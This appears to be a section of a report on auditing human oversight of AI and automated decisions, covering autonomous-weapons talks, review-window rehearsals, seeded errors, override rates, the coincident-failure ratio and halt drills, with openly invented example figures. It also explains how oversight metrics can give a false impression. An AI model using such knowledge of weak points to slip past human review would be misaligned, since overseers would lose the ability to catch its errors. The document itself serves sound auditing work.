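The expert group had already agreed on a report in September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the group's chair presenting the report to a preparatory meeting. He said it requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and specifies how people exercise that control and judgement.

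An earlier draft would have given an inspector more to check. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working document, called for limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate, and on how many attacks it may make by itself. It also said states should be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", test it in realistic simulations and take measures against automation bias. It gave no times or error rates. By September, the text had lost some of its measurable content. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Without a record of who saw what and when, nobody can reconstruct how long a review took.

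States also disagree about what the agreed words mean. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye said the words don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Under either position, the state that uses the weapon would also judge whether its control was good enough.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It raised the problem that a target's status can change after review, which a review window can't solve by itself. For example, a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time of the strike. A reviewer's confirmation of a tank stays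 valid for longer because the tank's identity doesn't change. Earlier versions of the experts' text contained the proposed restriction, but the July draft did not.

### Timing every stage

The first step in a rehearsal is to timestamp each stage, from the event to the end of the action. All the clocks must be synchronized, because a five-second difference between the sensor's clock and the reviewer's would badly distort the measurement of a short window.

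Take the duty officer at the mountain road, whose plan allows 60 seconds for review. The organisation rehearses a debris flow at 3 a.m., during a simulated storm in which other alerts keep arriving. These are invented results, in seconds after the event:

| Stage | Plan | Rehearsal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software finishes its prediction | 20 | 22 |
| Alert reaches the screen | 30 | 38 |
| Officer opens the alert | 30 | 51 |
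| Officer decides to close the road | 90 | 88 |
| Crossing is clear | 120 | 131 |
| Flow arrives | 120 | 120 |

The officer spent 37 of the planned 60 seconds on the alert and decided two seconds before the planned deadline, but the crossing cleared 11 seconds too late. Clearing it took 43 seconds instead of 30, so the officer had to decide by second 77. The actual review window was 39 seconds, and the officer spent 13 of those on another alert. A monthly report that compared review times with the planned window would have counted this case as a success.

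One rehearsal can't show how often the whole sequence finishes in time. To show with 95% confidence that more than 95% of cases finish in time, at least 59 rehearsals are needed, all of them on time. If exactly 5% of cases were late, the chance of 59 on-time rehearsals in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If one rehearsal is late, the number needed rises to 93. The result applies only to conditions like those rehearsed, so rehearsals on quiet afternoons don't show whether the officer can finish in time during busier periods.

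### Comparing positions with surveyed truth

To check an accuracy tolerance, an auditor picks places whose true positions are known from a survey, has the system report their positions, and measures how far each report is from the true position. If the tolerance is 150 metres in 95% of cases, 59 independent reports, all within 150 metres, are enough to show with 95% confidence that the system meets it.

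Getting independent test points is the hard part. If the map of one valley is 200 metres off, every report from that valley will share the error, so 59 reports from there provide little more evidence than one. The auditor should spread the test points over the areas and seasons in which the system will operate and the sensors it will use. Plotting the direction of each error as well as its size also helps, because a constant offset then shows up as a cluster on one side.

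The survey has to be much more accurate than the system. If the system's errors have a standard deviation of 10 metres on each axis and the survey's have 5, the measured differences will have a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or 11.2 metres, and the system will look 12% worse than it is. With a survey error of 1 metre, the effect is half a per cent. For a moving object, the auditor also needs to know where it was when the reviewer acted. Comparing the report with the position at detection would leave out the error that builds up during review.

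The US military certifies the people who measure coordinates, but this check is still needed when software produces the position. The check doesn't confirm what is at that position. To confirm that, someone has to visit the place or consult a recent source that the system didn't use.

### Counting what expired

Reports on review times often include only the cases that somebody reviewed. Suppose 100 alerts arrive, reviewers answer 57 of them in a median of 40 seconds, and the other 43 expire. The published median would be 40 seconds, and it would probably fall if staff let more of the difficult cases expire.

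The auditor should start with every recommendation the system issued and record whether each was approved, rejected or expired. For the expired ones, the log should show what the default action did and whether the recommendation later proved right. Expired recommendations that nobody opened suggest too few staff or alerts that are easy to miss. If reviewers opened most of the expired recommendations but still ran out of time, the screen may lack the evidence they need.

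### Why override rates and review times mislead

Many organisations already record how often reviewers overrule the machine. Suppose an AI makes 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and three teams review the same set:

| Team | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Override rate | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 0 | 5% | 100% |
| B | 50 | 50 | 5% | 50% |
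| C | 5 | 95 | 5% | 5% |

Team C rejects one recommendation in twenty at random. Its override rate equals the AI's error rate, as the perfect team's does. Comparing the two rates, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests, exposes a reviewer who never overrides a flawed system, but it can't tell these three teams apart.

The same ambiguity arises in practice. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Without a record of which recommendations were wrong, we can't tell whether the officers stopped most of the bad ones or hardly any.

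A low override rate can also reflect pressure on reviewers not to disagree. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, and its advisers had the authority to change the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. An auditor could not treat a low override rate in those offices as evidence that the algorithm was accurate.

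Review time has a similar weakness, because a reviewer who took forty seconds may have compared six sensors, read a persuasive explanation or been interrupted by a phone call. Comparing the same reviewer's times on correct and wrong recommendations is more informative. Someone who checks the evidence will usually slow down when it conflicts with the machine's answer, so identical times for both are a reason to investigate further. But this comparison requires recommendations that are known to be wrong.

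### Seeding errors

EDPS recommends Threat Image Projection, a method used in airport-style X-ray screening, as a model. It inserts realistic but fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments. Screeners try to spot them and learn immediately whether they succeeded. An AI review queue could contain seeded errors in the same way. The system has to intercept any that a reviewer approves, so that a test never leads to a real road closure or drug dose.

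Suppose the organisation in charge of the mountain road wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its officers catch more than 90% of wrong recommendations. If the true catch rate were exactly 90%, they would catch 29 seeded errors in a row with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. For 28 in a row, the probability is 5.2%, which is above the 5% limit, so officers with no misses must catch at least 29. With one miss, they need 45 out of 46, and with two, 59 out of 61.

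Such a small test fails many good teams. Officers who catch 95% of errors on average have only a 23% chance of catching all 29, and those who catch 99% still fail one time in four. To give the officers who catch 95% about an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs roughly 200 seeded errors and can allow 12 misses. If an officer reviews 60 cases a day and one in 50 contains a seeded error, it takes about five working weeks to get through 29 errors and eight months to get through 200. Pooling the results of several officers is faster, but the average can hide one who needs help. If nine officers catch every error and the tenth catches half, the group's catch rate is still 95%.

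An officer who rejected every recommendation would also score 29 out of 29. The test therefore needs to include correct recommendations that look about as suspicious as the seeded errors, and to limit how many correct recommendations the officers may reject.

The seeded errors have to include the kinds of mistakes that matter. A test with 29 coordinates in the middle of a lake would not show whether analysts would notice a school that an old database entry describes as a military building. To claim that analysts catch 90% of each of four kinds of error, a test needs at least 29 errors of each kind, or 116 in total.

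Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the auditor plants an error in one case in 50, the officers see about 20 planted errors for each real one. People search more carefully when there is more to find, so the measured catch rate probably holds only while the seeding continues, which is a reason to make it permanent. However, each planted case takes up time in which a real one may be waiting, so the auditor should be able to switch seeding off during a storm.

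### Are real errors harder than seeded ones?

An auditor who invents errors may make them too obvious. The machine's own mistakes tend to look plausible, because they come from the same process as its correct answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this with a "coincident-failure ratio", which is the checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors divided by the miss rate on errors that someone seeded independently. If officers miss 5% of the seeded errors and 20% of the real ones, the ratio is 4, and the seeded test overstates their performance because they catch 95% of seeded errors but only 80% of real ones. The ratio was designed for software that checks software, but the calculation is the same for a person.

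To find the real errors that reviewers missed, someone has to recheck a sample of approved cases with plenty of time and better evidence. EDPS warns that such sampling finds harm only after it has happened and can overlook groups for whom the system works badly. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

The auditor then has to weight each group's results by the group's size. Suppose 900 approved recommendations came with high confidence and 1% of them are wrong, while 100 came with low confidence and 10% of them are wrong. The overall error rate is 1.9%. An auditor who checks 50 from each group and pools the results without weighting them would report 5.5% on average.

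*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that, when volume is high, auditing a sample of the automatic actions taken within set limits may catch more errors than asking people to approve every action. This is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no experiment. The hypothesis is plausible only for actions that can be undone, because an audit may find an error days after the action.

The paper also pairs each condition for effective review with an indicator. It was written for software security, but most of the indicators would work for any approval queue. The last column lists ways in which each could still give a false impression:

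| Condition | Indicator | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded errors without the machine's help | Reviewers may do worse once they see its answer |
| Time | Median review time against the window; length of the queue | The median omits slow and expired cases |
| Information | Decision records checked for missing fields | A complete record can contain outdated facts |
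| Judgement before the machine's verdict | Share of decisions with an earlier judgement on record; rate of disagreement | Reviewers may enter a careless first answer |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded errors over time; override rate against the error rate | Seeded errors may be too easy |
| Independence | Reporting lines and declared conflicts of interest | Independent staff may rely on the same faulty data |
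| Authority to halt | Time to halt in drills | Staff may know that a drill is coming |

### Drilling the halt

A halt drill tests whether people can stop an action that has already begun. It measures the time from the first sign of trouble until the action stops, which may be well after somebody presses the stop button.

Suppose a hospital pump has started a wrong dose by default, and the dose will harm the patient after five minutes. In an unannounced drill at night, a nurse takes 70 seconds to notice the alarm, 150 to find a colleague with the authorisation code, and 50 to reach the pump and stop it. The total is 270 seconds, 30 under the limit. In the next drill, the stop button works again, but the colleague is on another ward and stopping the pump takes seven minutes. The hospital could fix the problem by giving every nurse on the ward the code, which would cut more than two minutes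 from even the first drill.

Few organisations will run enough drills to prove a success rate. A halt that works only half the time would still pass all four quarterly drills in one year out of 16. Drills are more useful for finding particular faults, so organisers should vary the conditions each time by removing the person who usually responds, cutting a communication link, or starting during a shift change.
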